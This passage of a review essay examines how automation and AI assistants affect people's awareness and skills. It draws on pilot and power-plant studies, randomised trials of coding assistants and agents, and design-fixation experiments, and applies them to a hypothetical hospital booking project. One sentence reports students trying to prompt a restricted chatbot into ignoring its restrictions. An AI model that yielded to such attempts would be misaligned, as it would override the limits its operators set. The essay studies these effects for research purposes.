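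The crews' own ratings complicate the result further. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides on this and three related studies, reports that operators had more difficulty cooperating with the system and keeping up with the procedure at higher levels of automation, and that both effects were statistically significant. Endsley has pointed out that people's ratings of their own awareness are unreliable, but these operators were reporting difficulty rather than claiming to be in control. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight, which seems fair.

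*The Harder They Fall* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) answered the criticisms with data from two more scenarios. The added data gave the researchers a 94% chance of detecting the kind of effect they were looking for, and they again found no effect of automation on response time or task performance. They also thought it unfair to criticise their measure of awareness as indirect when the meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures. The new analysis largely deals with the complaint about sample size, but it doesn't address the issue of the valve because the procedure system still did not fail.

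Jamieson and Skraaning also have a point about the valve. In real accidents, automation often works as intended but receives bad information from a faulty sensor, and the crew has to deal with the result whichever part is to blame. Operators need to cope with both kinds of failure, and the experiment is good evidence about one of them.

In design work, mistakes by the agent are more common than failures outside it. When the booking agent assumes that every appointment is a single slot, it builds its own mistake into the service. The crews were also following a written procedure prepared in advance by people, while the booking agent makes up its own plan. The crews' results are therefore more reassuring about an agent that renames files according to a checklist than about one that decides what an appointment is.

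Jamieson and Skraaning's other studies raise the more basic problem that the level of automation may be hard to define in complex work. In one study, experts had designed six power plant scenarios with different levels of automation. The researchers tried to confirm the classification from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on whether they counted actions or measured how long each device was active. Some airlines also ranked their cockpit systems by level of automation, then dropped the ranking because pilots combine the systems in ways that don't fit a single scale.

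The same is true of the booking project. The agent may write nearly all the tests, draft half the screens and have no part in deciding which clinics join first. The team would learn more by asking who decided what an appointment is and who chose the ten-minute limit than by asking how automated the project is.

### Which skills airline pilots keep

A person who has lost track of a design can read up on it, but recovering a lost skill may take much longer. The most detailed evidence on automation and skill comes from *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). The researchers tested 16 airline pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They distinguished hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, from cognitive skills, such as working out where the aircraft is and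 what to do next.

In the test of hand-eye skills, the pilots flew the same kinds of routes with less help each time. First the autopilot flew the aircraft. Then the pilots flew by hand with a flight director, a display that told them how to steer. Finally they flew by hand without it. Only two of the 16 said they practised flying without either system at least sometimes.

The pilots coped fairly well. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. In the busier task of abandoning a landing and climbing away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions. Casner and colleagues concluded that the skills were mostly intact but would benefit from some practice. With so few pilots,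 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

To test cognitive skills, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had learned this in training, but none had practised it recently. The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the warnings that would normally identify the fault.

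Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune the radio to a beacon. But on five of 32 occasions they strayed from their assigned altitude, by an average of 4,686 feet. Casner and colleagues saw more frequent and more serious problems in the cognitive tasks than in the hand flying. The pilots had particular trouble keeping track of their position without a map, deciding on the next step and recognising failed instruments. Casner told Inside Science that flying without these aids is "flat-out intellectual work", because the pilot has to hold a picture of the flight in mind and keep updating it.

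About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Their minds wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director and 7% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. The researchers suggest that people may keep their cognitive skills if they stay mentally engaged while they supervise. The relationship could also arise because pilots who are less interested in navigation both daydream more and navigate worse.

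Casner and colleagues inferred the decline from the pilots' training and could not measure how much skill had been lost, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. An older study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, published in 1971, gives stronger evidence of skill loss because it tested the same pilots before and after a break. They trained pilots to a set standard and tested them again after four months without flying. Well-learned hand-eye skills held up, but cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, while a pilot who supervises an autopilot still gets some practice.

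If design skills fade in the same way, a designer could easily misjudge the loss. Someone who has spent two years approving an agent's screens may open the drawing program, still remember every shortcut, and conclude that nothing has changed. The harder part of designing the booking service is keeping track of what the patient already knows at each step, what must come next and what seems to be missing. That is more like navigating without a map than like steering. Casner's pilots had all learned to navigate the old way first, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to people like the junior developer, who may never learn.

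Flight planning is closer to design than flying is. Air traffic control tells a pilot what altitude to hold, but a flight planner has to weigh the route, fuel and weather against one another, and several plans may be acceptable. Volz, Dorneich and colleagues used flight planning to study whether automation affects how well people retain cognitive skills. The National Academies cite a 2016 experiment by Volz and colleagues as evidence that people retain skills better when they alternate between manual and automated work. Flight planning still differs from the booking team's work, because a planner can check the fuel calculation before take-off and the team has no calculation that would reveal its mistake about appointments.

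### What carries over to design

People lose more situational awareness when a machine makes their choices than when it gives them information, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to design work. It does not depend on speed or aircraft controls, and the explanation, that people remember what they have worked out themselves, applies to choosing a flow as much as to choosing a route. The National Academies add that people are furthest out of the loop when AI completes a whole function, from gathering the information to carrying out the action. An agent that turns a one-page brief into a working service completes a whole function in this sense.

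The findings about slow recovery apply less well to design work, because design teams usually have time. They mainly need to understand the problem eventually, and experiments that stop measuring after a few minutes do not show whether people would.

Designers can also face a longer delay than people in simulators, who have to step in soon after they were last watching, while the earlier events are still fairly fresh in their minds. In March, the booking team may approve the agent's idea of what an appointment is, and the hospital may not discover until September that patients are turning up for scans without their blood tests. By then the designer may have forgotten the discussion or moved to another job. For design work, simulator experiments could therefore exaggerate the harm from slow reactions and understate the harm from forgetting.

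Another difference is that many simulated failures are obvious. When an expert system stops giving advice, the operator knows there is a problem and only has to deal with it. A design agent seldom stops in a way that reveals its mistake, so the team has to suspect the work before it can investigate. Similarly, the National Academies say that displays explaining what an AI system is doing help only once a person is paying attention to the system. Most experiments also include several failures in one session. People are often poor at detecting the first failure and better at detecting later ones, because they have started to expect them.

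In most experiments the automation fails at random, so participants can't learn when to expect failures. A team that uses the same agent for months might learn that it often mishandles exceptions to the rules, and check those first. Supervision could therefore work better in practice than in the laboratory, at least until the agent changes.

Scoring is the hardest part of these experiments to transfer to design work. Casner and colleagues could count an error whenever a pilot was more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, but a booking service has no assigned correct layout. One version may let most patients book in under a minute but confuse people who need an interpreter, while another is slower and clearer. If an agent makes booking faster but more confusing for people who need an interpreter, its measured effect on performance depends on which outcome the researchers chose to measure.

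Researchers could avoid part of this problem by planting a known mistake, such as the single-slot appointment, in an agent's work and recording whether people find it. That would give them a clear score for detection, but they would still need other measures of whether the repaired design was good and whether the same people could have designed a better one themselves.

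## Randomised trials with AI assistants and coding agents

In a randomised trial, people are assigned at random to work with or without an AI tool, so differences in the results are unlikely to come from differences between the people. Several trials have tested what people understand, or can do alone, after using AI for programming or schoolwork.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote two short Java programs, one alone and one with a chat assistant. They also read the description of a third program without writing it. The experimenters then altered details in all three programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find the errors.

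People knew there were errors to find, and they found 88.5% of them in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the assistant and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Prompting and checking evidently gave them some understanding of the code, but less than writing it did. The assistant cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, and the search for errors took only half a minute longer.

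Memory probably explains much of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own program and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted one. They searched a few dozen lines within the same session, so memory would help less with a project from the previous year.

### A coding agent compared with a restricted chatbot

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that edits people's code. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

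One group of students used an agent based on GPT-4.1, which edited their code directly, summarised its changes and let them accept or reject the edits. The other group used a chatbot based on the same model, which could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines. These students had to write or adapt the code themselves, although five tried to prompt the chatbot into ignoring its restrictions. No group worked without AI, so the trial compares only two ways of using it.

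Participants who used an agent met more of the requirements and finished sooner. All participants then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, seeing only short excerpts of it.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent excerpts comes from it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
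| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four kinds of question, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. Agent users could barely recognise their own code when choosing between two excerpts, a task where guessing would be right half the time. But they predicted the effects of a change as well as chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how their website behaves.

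The questions resemble the freeze test in flight simulators, because the students could not look anything up. Agent users had more to remember, which may account for part of the gap. The file containing most of the game's logic averaged 125 lines for them and 83 for chatbot users. The researchers did check whether chatbot users got easier questions because their games were less complete. This seems unlikely, since the quality of a student's game hardly predicted their score.

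### Extending the code without the agent

In the last part of the trial, students had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: a win for occupying all four corners, a different colour for each player and a reset button. Both groups now had the restricted chatbot. Students who had used the agent scored about 4 percentage points higher, but this difference was far from statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a 16-point disadvantage to a 24-point advantage.

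Two opposing effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. Students started from the code they had already submitted, and agent users had better code. For example, a student whose game could not detect a winner had to fix that before adding a new way to win. In the researchers' statistical model, better starting code gained agent users about 18 points, while weaker comprehension lost them about 20. Neither effect accounted for the remaining 6 points or so in the model.

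The result reverses when the researchers control for the accuracy of students' first versions, which was higher for agent users. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, agent users do worse because their comprehension is weaker.

However, randomisation does not fully protect this comparison from bias, because the tool affected how good the first version was. A chatbot user who submitted a perfect game had done most of the work and was probably a strong programmer, while almost anyone could submit one with the agent. The researchers adjusted for this using a 12-question test of web programming, but such a short test cannot capture all the differences in ability. Agent users also had only five minutes to practise with the chatbot, which the other group had been using all along. Randomisation does support the finding that the two groups extended their code about equally well.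 The explanation that agent users had better code but understood it less well is plausible but less certain.

If the same thing happened in the hospital booking project, the agent would leave the team with good code that nobody understood well. For a reset button, the benefit of the good code and the harm of the weak understanding might cancel out. Double-length appointments for interpreters affect the calendar, the reminders and the slot holds, so weak understanding could do more harm there.

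### Who understood the agent's code

Students who did better on the web programming test understood their code better, whichever tool they used. But among agent users, test scores did not predict how good the first version of the game was, so a manager could not have told from the games alone which of these students knew the most.

Students' comprehension also varied with how they reviewed the agent's work. Seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, and six who let changes through by sending another prompt averaged 62%. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot users' average. They also had more background knowledge than the others, so the review method may not explain why they outscored the students who kept prompting.

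Agent users knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." In both this trial and Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their understanding higher tended to do better on the test. This is more encouraging than the very weak link Endsley reported between people's actual awareness and their own ratings of it. The ratings were still a rough guide, since just over half of Oertel and colleagues' participants gave the same rating to the code they had written and the code they had generated.

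### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether developers learn a new skill while an AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept running alongside other functions and a program that retrieved records. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. Participants then took a quiz without AI.

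The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The AI group's average was therefore about a quarter lower, but the paper reports the gap as "17%", which is easy to misread as a proportional drop. The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points and doesn't quite match. Either gap is large for such a short session, and the difference is statistically significant.

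AI users did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. They ran into fewer errors, a median of one compared with three in the other group. The gap in quiz scores was largest for questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think people learned the Trio library partly by fixing their own mistakes, because to fix some of the errors, they had to work out how Trio handles waiting tasks.

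They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
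| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The trial shows that giving people this assistant reduced what they learned. It does not show that asking the AI for explanations prevents this loss, because participants chose these patterns of use themselves. Someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have learned more with any tool. The highest average, 86%, also comes from only two people, so telling the four people who delegated everything to ask more questions might not have raised their scores that far.

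Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it also made no notable difference. The booking team's junior developer probably wouldn't learn much just from retyping an agent's slot-locking code.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require less participation, but their trial did not test this. Balepur and colleagues tested how well people understood one program, rather than learning. Both trials are consistent with the idea that people take in less when they do less of the work.

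### Working alone after using AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people. The tasks used skills that most adults had learned at school, rather than requiring them to learn a library. In two of the trials, participants solved fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, and could get one by typing "answer?" The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third trial used the same design with reading comprehension.

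| Trial | Solved alone, no earlier AI | Solved alone, after AI | Skipped, no earlier AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second trial | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but AI users could pass that threshold without knowing how to do fractions. The AI group may therefore have kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second trial used an unaided pretest instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

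In the second trial, participants again chose how to use the AI, and 61% of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as participants who never had the AI.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions. The group without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, so it was better warmed up. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. That feeling could affect participants more than it would affect a designer with a client waiting, because participants were paid the same whether or not they tried. The trials tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

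A larger school trial found a similar pattern over a longer period of practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without GPT-4. A version of the tutor with more safeguards largely avoided this harm.

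### The logic-puzzle experiment

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 adults before and after a 20-minute session in which some could get hints from a simulated AI that was always right. Participants worked alone in both tests. Each puzzle required them to put six objects in order using five clues. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each hint revealed where one object belonged and took away either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

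All three groups improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 among people with no access to hints, 1.66 among those with expensive hints and 1.32 among those with cheap ones. The evidence that improvement differed between the no-hint and cheap-hint groups is weak, because the difference passes only a lenient statistical test. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had been offered cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had none.

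Of the 82 people who could buy hints, 33 never did, which makes any effect of the hints harder to detect. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved slightly more, while the number of hints they requested made no difference. The first finding is a correlation and is only just distinguishable from zero. If it reflects a real effect, the booking team's designer would do better to sketch a flow before asking the agent for one than to limit the number of requests.

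In this experiment, even the people with cheap hints finished better than they started, but their gain was smaller. That is closer to a mild form of never-skilling than to deskilling, which means losing a skill.

### Trials that found no loss

Some experiments have found no harm, including two cited by Oertel and colleagues. One, by Alakmeh and colleagues, had 21 participants and found no major difference in comprehension between people who programmed with AI and people who did not. In the other, with 15 participants, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot improved performance on an existing codebase but not comprehension of it. With so few participants, either experiment could have missed a difference as large as the 8.5-point gap that Oertel and colleagues found.

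*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people immediately but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards. In an earlier study of novices learning Python, AI improved their code without significantly affecting what they remembered straight away or a week later.

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) mention that study in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, but found a loss in their own. Their 55 first-year students completed three short C programming tasks with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. ChatGPT users scored 89% on the tasks and web search users scored 69%. On questions about the work afterwards, ChatGPT users scored 41% and web search users scored 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so ChatGPT users seem to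 have learned less initially.

Evidence of a gain is harder to interpret. Bergh and colleagues cite a study in which programming students with ChatGPT scored higher on computational thinking than a control group, and another in which students working with an AI agent achieved more than students collaborating in the usual way. These results give reason to doubt that AI always impairs learning. But a higher computational thinking score does not show that a student can write a better program alone. Bergh and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of AI tools in programming education, which found that students who used the tools worked faster and better but did not learn significantly more.

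### What the trials measure

The six main trials differ in what they compare and what they test, so their results should not be averaged.

| Trial | Tool | Comparison | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o chat assistant | Web search | Took a quiz on a library that was new to them |
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated hints | No help | Solved more puzzles of the same kind |
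| Oertel and colleagues | Qwen3-32B chat assistant | Writing alone | Found errors in their own programs |
| Balepur and colleagues | GPT-4.1 agent | Restricted chatbot | Answered questions about their own program and extended it |
| Bergh and colleagues | ChatGPT-4.5 | Web search | Recalled programming concepts and details of their own solutions |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 chat assistant | No help | Did arithmetic and reading they had learned years before |

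The trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Wu and colleagues are about learning something new. They apply most to the booking team's junior developer, but also to the senior developer when the hospital switches to an unfamiliar database. Shen and Tamkin found that people using AI scored lower at every level of experience, so expertise in one area may not protect people from this effect when they are learning another.

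Oertel et al. and Balepur et al. tested whether people understood their own product, as a team must when the interpreter request arrives. Bergh et al. asked students about both general knowledge and their own work.

Only Liu and colleagues tested skills that people already had before the trial, and their participants used the AI for a few minutes. None of the six trials tested whether experienced designers or developers lose a skill after delegating the work to AI for a long time. The trials therefore provide stronger evidence for never-skilling and weak understanding than for deskilling.

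How well experienced developers perform with AI help can also differ from how well they understand the work. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten experienced developers using a Copilot agent on an unfamiliar codebase. For eight, the quality of the work matched how well they could explain it. One of the remaining two passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the agent caused the mismatch.

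All the programming tasks came with a clear description of what to build, so students making zic-zac-zoe never had to ask what counts as a turn. The booking team's worst mistake was about a question of this kind, namely what counts as an appointment. The trials are therefore better evidence about understanding code than about framing a problem. Experiments on visual and engineering design come closer to testing problem framing.

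### No trial has followed experts for months

None of these trials followed experienced designers or developers for months. Most tested people within the same session, and Bergh and colleagues waited two days before testing them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions one study that ran for several weeks. AI helped people while they used it, but over the weeks their accuracy before each use did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after each use declined. The decline is a warning sign, but because it was measured right after people used AI, it could be temporary, like the one Liu and colleagues found.

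Longer studies of professionals exist, but they are not trials. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed software engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 answered both times. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that those who used AI both wrote and deleted much more code. Neither study measured what participants could still do without AI.

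A long trial would be difficult to run because people don't like giving up AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did. The researchers eventually moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings. Recording screens is reasonable for an hour but would be intrusive for six months, and few employers would ban agents for half their staff. It may be easier to compare people who delegate everything with people who do one project in five by hand, and to test both groups without AI before and after the trial.

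### What stronger agents might change

The models in these trials are old, including GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025. Bergh and colleagues' students used ChatGPT-4.5, while the researchers wrote their statistical code with the much newer Claude Fable 5.1. The tasks were also small enough for a current agent to finish from a single prompt. Shen and Tamkin's finding that AI saved no significant time is probably the most outdated result, because participants spent the time they would have saved writing questions to a chat assistant.

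Stronger agents could make the loss of understanding worse. The agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study sent about six prompts each, and they had to think at least a little about what the game still lacked to write each one. If an agent gets everything right the first time, its user may never look at the code. Users would also see fewer errors, and Shen and Tamkin think that encountering errors helped people learn. A project that takes an agent a whole day also leaves a person with far more to understand than a five-by-five board game does.

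There are also reasons to expect improvement. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model's code might match what developers expect and so be easier to understand. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, agent users with shorter programs understood them better, and several said that clear names and a tidy structure made the code easier to extend. Developers could train agents to write this way. A stronger agent can also answer questions about its own work more accurately, but people still have to think of them.

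Better agents may also reduce the need for some of this understanding. Balepur and colleagues took the agent away before the extension task, but a team in late 2026 would normally keep it and ask it to add the reset button. In a more realistic test, participants would keep the agent and researchers would plant a subtle mistake in its extension. In the booking service, for example, the agent might double the length of an interpreter appointment but leave the patient's blood test at its old time, which now falls in the middle of the consultation.

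## Experiments on design tasks

Some experiments on interfaces, characters, products and engineering parts leave people more to decide than the programming trials, where participants were told what to build. They measure three outcomes: the quality of the finished design, the variety of ideas, and how well people work afterwards without AI. Only the last directly tests people's own skill.

### Speed and quality

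*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written prompts into working interface designs. All four researchers work for Figma, though an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty product designers and 50 product managers each converted a social media app to dark mode, added a "Help and Support" option to a menu, and made a comment panel open when someone clicked an icon. Half of each group had Figma Make, and the other half edited by hand.

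| Effect of having Figma Make | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who finished the comment panel | 2 points higher | 38 points higher |
| Time on dark mode | 1 min 21 s longer | 3 min 13 s shorter |
| Time on the menu | 1 min 10 s shorter | 4 min 34 s shorter |
| Time on the comment panel | 7 min 41 s shorter | 15 min shorter |

Of the three tasks, designers saved a statistically significant amount of time only on the comment panel. Over all three, they saved seven and a half minutes in one statistical model, which is barely significant, and about three minutes in another, which is not significant. The times exclude anyone who failed to finish a task. Since the tool helped more managers finish the comment panel, the managers timed with and without it on that task may not have been equally able.

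Everyone had a picture of the finished screen to copy, so the trial shows how quickly people carry out someone else's decision. The moderators checked only whether the result matched the picture. Participants also rated their own work, and 20% of those with Figma Make thought it was much better than what they could make outside the study, compared with 2% of the others. Managers accounted for most of this difference.

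None of this is evidence of deskilling, because most of the managers had little interface design skill to lose and nobody had to work without the tool afterwards. A tool like this might improve a team's awareness. For example, the researcher on the hospital booking team could mock up a screen in ten minutes and show it to the booking clerks, who would soon point out that many patients need a blood test first.

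Some older engineering experiments suggest that good designers can do worse with AI. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave remote teams a design problem that changed abruptly partway through. Help from a deep-learning system improved the results of low-performing teams, but only until the problem changed. High-performing teams did worse with the system both before and after the change.

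Carnegie Mellon University's research summary *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes tests in which teams designed truss bridges. It attributes the strong teams' difficulties to cognitive overload and misplaced confidence. Overload is plausible, because a team that already has good ideas still has to spend time judging the AI's.

Later experiments were more favourable. In *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with AI performed better, adapted better to disruptions and explored more of the possible solutions. Wevolver describes another experiment, in which teams of either five people or three people and two AI teammates designed a fleet of delivery drones. Midway through, the researchers changed the problem in ways that the AI teammates could not detect. The mixed teams still did about as well as the all-human teams afterwards.

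Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore a reason for caution about one kind of AI help, but it does not establish that AI always holds strong teams back. Their system also predates today's language models, which let users discuss the suggestions they receive. Like the Figma Make trial, these experiments measured only how people performed with AI help.

### Design fixation

Design fixation is an attachment to an early example or idea that keeps designers from exploring others. In Jansson and Smith's classic experiments, people who saw an example solution produced about as many designs as people who did not, but their designs were more like the example. Fixation affects experienced designers as well as beginners, and they often do not notice it.

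*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an image generator helps people break away from an example. Sixty people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as they could for the face of a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone first saw a sample drawing of a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. A third then worked without further help, a third could search Google for images, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney.

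The researchers counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch. Their estimates imply that a typical sketch included roughly 24% of the features when the participant worked without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. Midjourney clearly increased copying compared with no help, but hardly more than image search did. Most of the harm seems to come from looking at pictures, AI-generated or not, while trying to come up with ideas.

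The other results are weaker. The researchers' model gives a 76% probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches and an 86% probability that it reduced their variety. This is partly because people spent time writing prompts instead of drawing. Originality very probably fell too, but by so little that the researchers called the effect negligible.

Participants' prompts help explain the copying. Of 117 prompts, 44% contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 57% mentioned a robot or chatbot. Midjourney returned many images of friendly robots, which participants then drew. One participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it".

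Other participants moved away from the robot but became fixated on something else. One typed "goddess", received pictures of a woman's face and drew three similar faces. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". Their score doesn't capture it, because a woman's face shares few features with the robot, so they may have underestimated how strongly participants fixated on the AI's images.

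The booking team could do the same through the wording of its prompt. If the prompt mentions "choosing a slot", the agent will probably return screens full of slots, and the team may spend an afternoon comparing calendars. Even if the team asks for a dozen flows, they could all repeat the same mistake.

Fixation can also make different people's work more alike. *FocusGen* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring visual designs, cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which a language model improved individuals' creative work but reduced the variety across people. Suppose twenty hospitals ask the same agent to design a booking service. Each might get a better design than its own staff would have drawn, but all twenty designs might treat an appointment as a single slot, and someone who looks at only one cannot see that the others share this assumption.

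Cheng and colleagues saw similar repetition when they had designers develop ideas for an electric scooter with an AI partner. Foldable scooters came up nine times, regardless of which users the designers had chosen, and each time the AI had suggested folding. The designers might have thought of it anyway, since folding is an obvious feature for a scooter, and the study had no group working without AI for comparison.

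*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* identifies a related difficulty in studies where people design with AI. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a participant wanted a feature in their prototype or the system supplied it. A hospital that invited patients to design their own booking screens with an agent would have the same trouble interpreting the results.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest rougher or unfinished images, because earlier research found that partial pictures cause less fixation. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) recommends asking a model to answer as a specific person, such as a retired politician who campaigned for library funding, though some personas work better than others. It also proposes showing designers AI-made variants of a successful design, so that they learn what makes it work instead of copying its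 surface. *FocusGen* notes that many existing tools only help designers vary things they already know they could vary. For example, a slider that changes a calendar's density won't prompt a designer to ask whether patients need a scan.

Fixation is not deskilling either. Designers fixated on examples long before AI, and someone who copies a robot today may have plenty of ideas tomorrow with a blank sheet of paper. Fixation could contribute to deskilling if designers got so used to adjusting an agent's first idea that they rarely practised producing their own, but a 20-minute experiment cannot show whether that happens.

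### Agents that settle too early

AI agents can also get stuck. In *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026) had agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro design a battery pack from standard cylindrical cells. The agents had to make the pack's capacity as large as possible, and at least 50 ampere-hours, while fitting the pack in a box and keeping it below 60°C. After each attempt, a program calculated the results and checked them against the requirements. An agent had up to 30 attempts but could stop early if it had a valid design and was confident that no meaningful improvement was possible.

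The researchers compared three arrangements, running each 30 times. In the simplest, one agent kept trying and received the program's feedback. In the second, the agent was also told to set goals, track its progress and consider alternatives. In the third, a second agent reviewed the design history and suggested a strategy.

| Arrangement | Average capacity (Ah) | Largest capacity (Ah) | Designs with about 6,000 cells or more | Average attempts |
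|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72 | 135 | 0 of 29 | 9.1 |
| One agent told to monitor itself | 106 | 192.5 | 9 of 30 | 9.1 |
| Agent with a second agent advising | 141 | 187.5 | 20 of 30 | 9.4 |

One run in the first arrangement produced no valid design. The researchers' own best design held 192.5 ampere-hours, and the single agent usually stopped far short of that, with most of its attempts unused.

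It often tried to solve overheating by leaving wider gaps between cells, which takes up room. Adding more cells in parallel works better, although it seems odd to cool a battery by adding more battery. The heat from each cell is

heat = current² × resistance

If twice as many cells share the current, each carries half as much and produces a quarter of the heat. The extra cells also store more charge.

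Xu and colleagues describe the early stopping as fixation, by analogy with human designers, but the agent may simply have treated a valid design as good enough. Either way, the result looks like a success to an engineer who reviews it, because the single agent's average design meets every requirement and has 44% more capacity than the minimum. The engineer cannot tell from the design that a pack with more than twice the capacity would fit in the same box.

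A reviewer who starts from such a design may look for improvements close to it, such as slightly narrower gaps, as people in the avatar experiment drew variations on the images they had seen. The battery study had no human participants, so this is only a prediction. If it is right, careful checking won't be enough, because it won't lead the reviewer to the better design.

Even with a second agent advising, the final capacities also ranged from 50 to 187.5 ampere-hours, so an engineer could learn little from one run. An engineer who ran the agent five times would at least see that very different answers were possible. Newer models may not stop as early, and an ordinary optimisation program, which the researchers deliberately withheld, might solve this problem better. A booking service has no capacity figure to maximise, so its designers would find it harder to notice that an agent had stopped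 too soon.

### Talking to an AI partner and supervising an agent

Cheng and colleagues studied what happens when a machine has information about what a designer is doing, whereas most research on awareness examines whether people know what a machine is doing. No suitable system existed, so they had people simulate part of one without telling the participants.

Twenty designers each developed concepts for an electric scooter and a headphone, using a different version of an AI partner for each product. For the aware version, a researcher watched the designer's screen. Every 60 to 90 seconds, a colleague relayed the researcher's description of the designer's activity and a picture of the canvas to GPT-4 Turbo. For the other version, the model received only general instructions about the current step. The designers mostly spoke to the AI, and it answered aloud.

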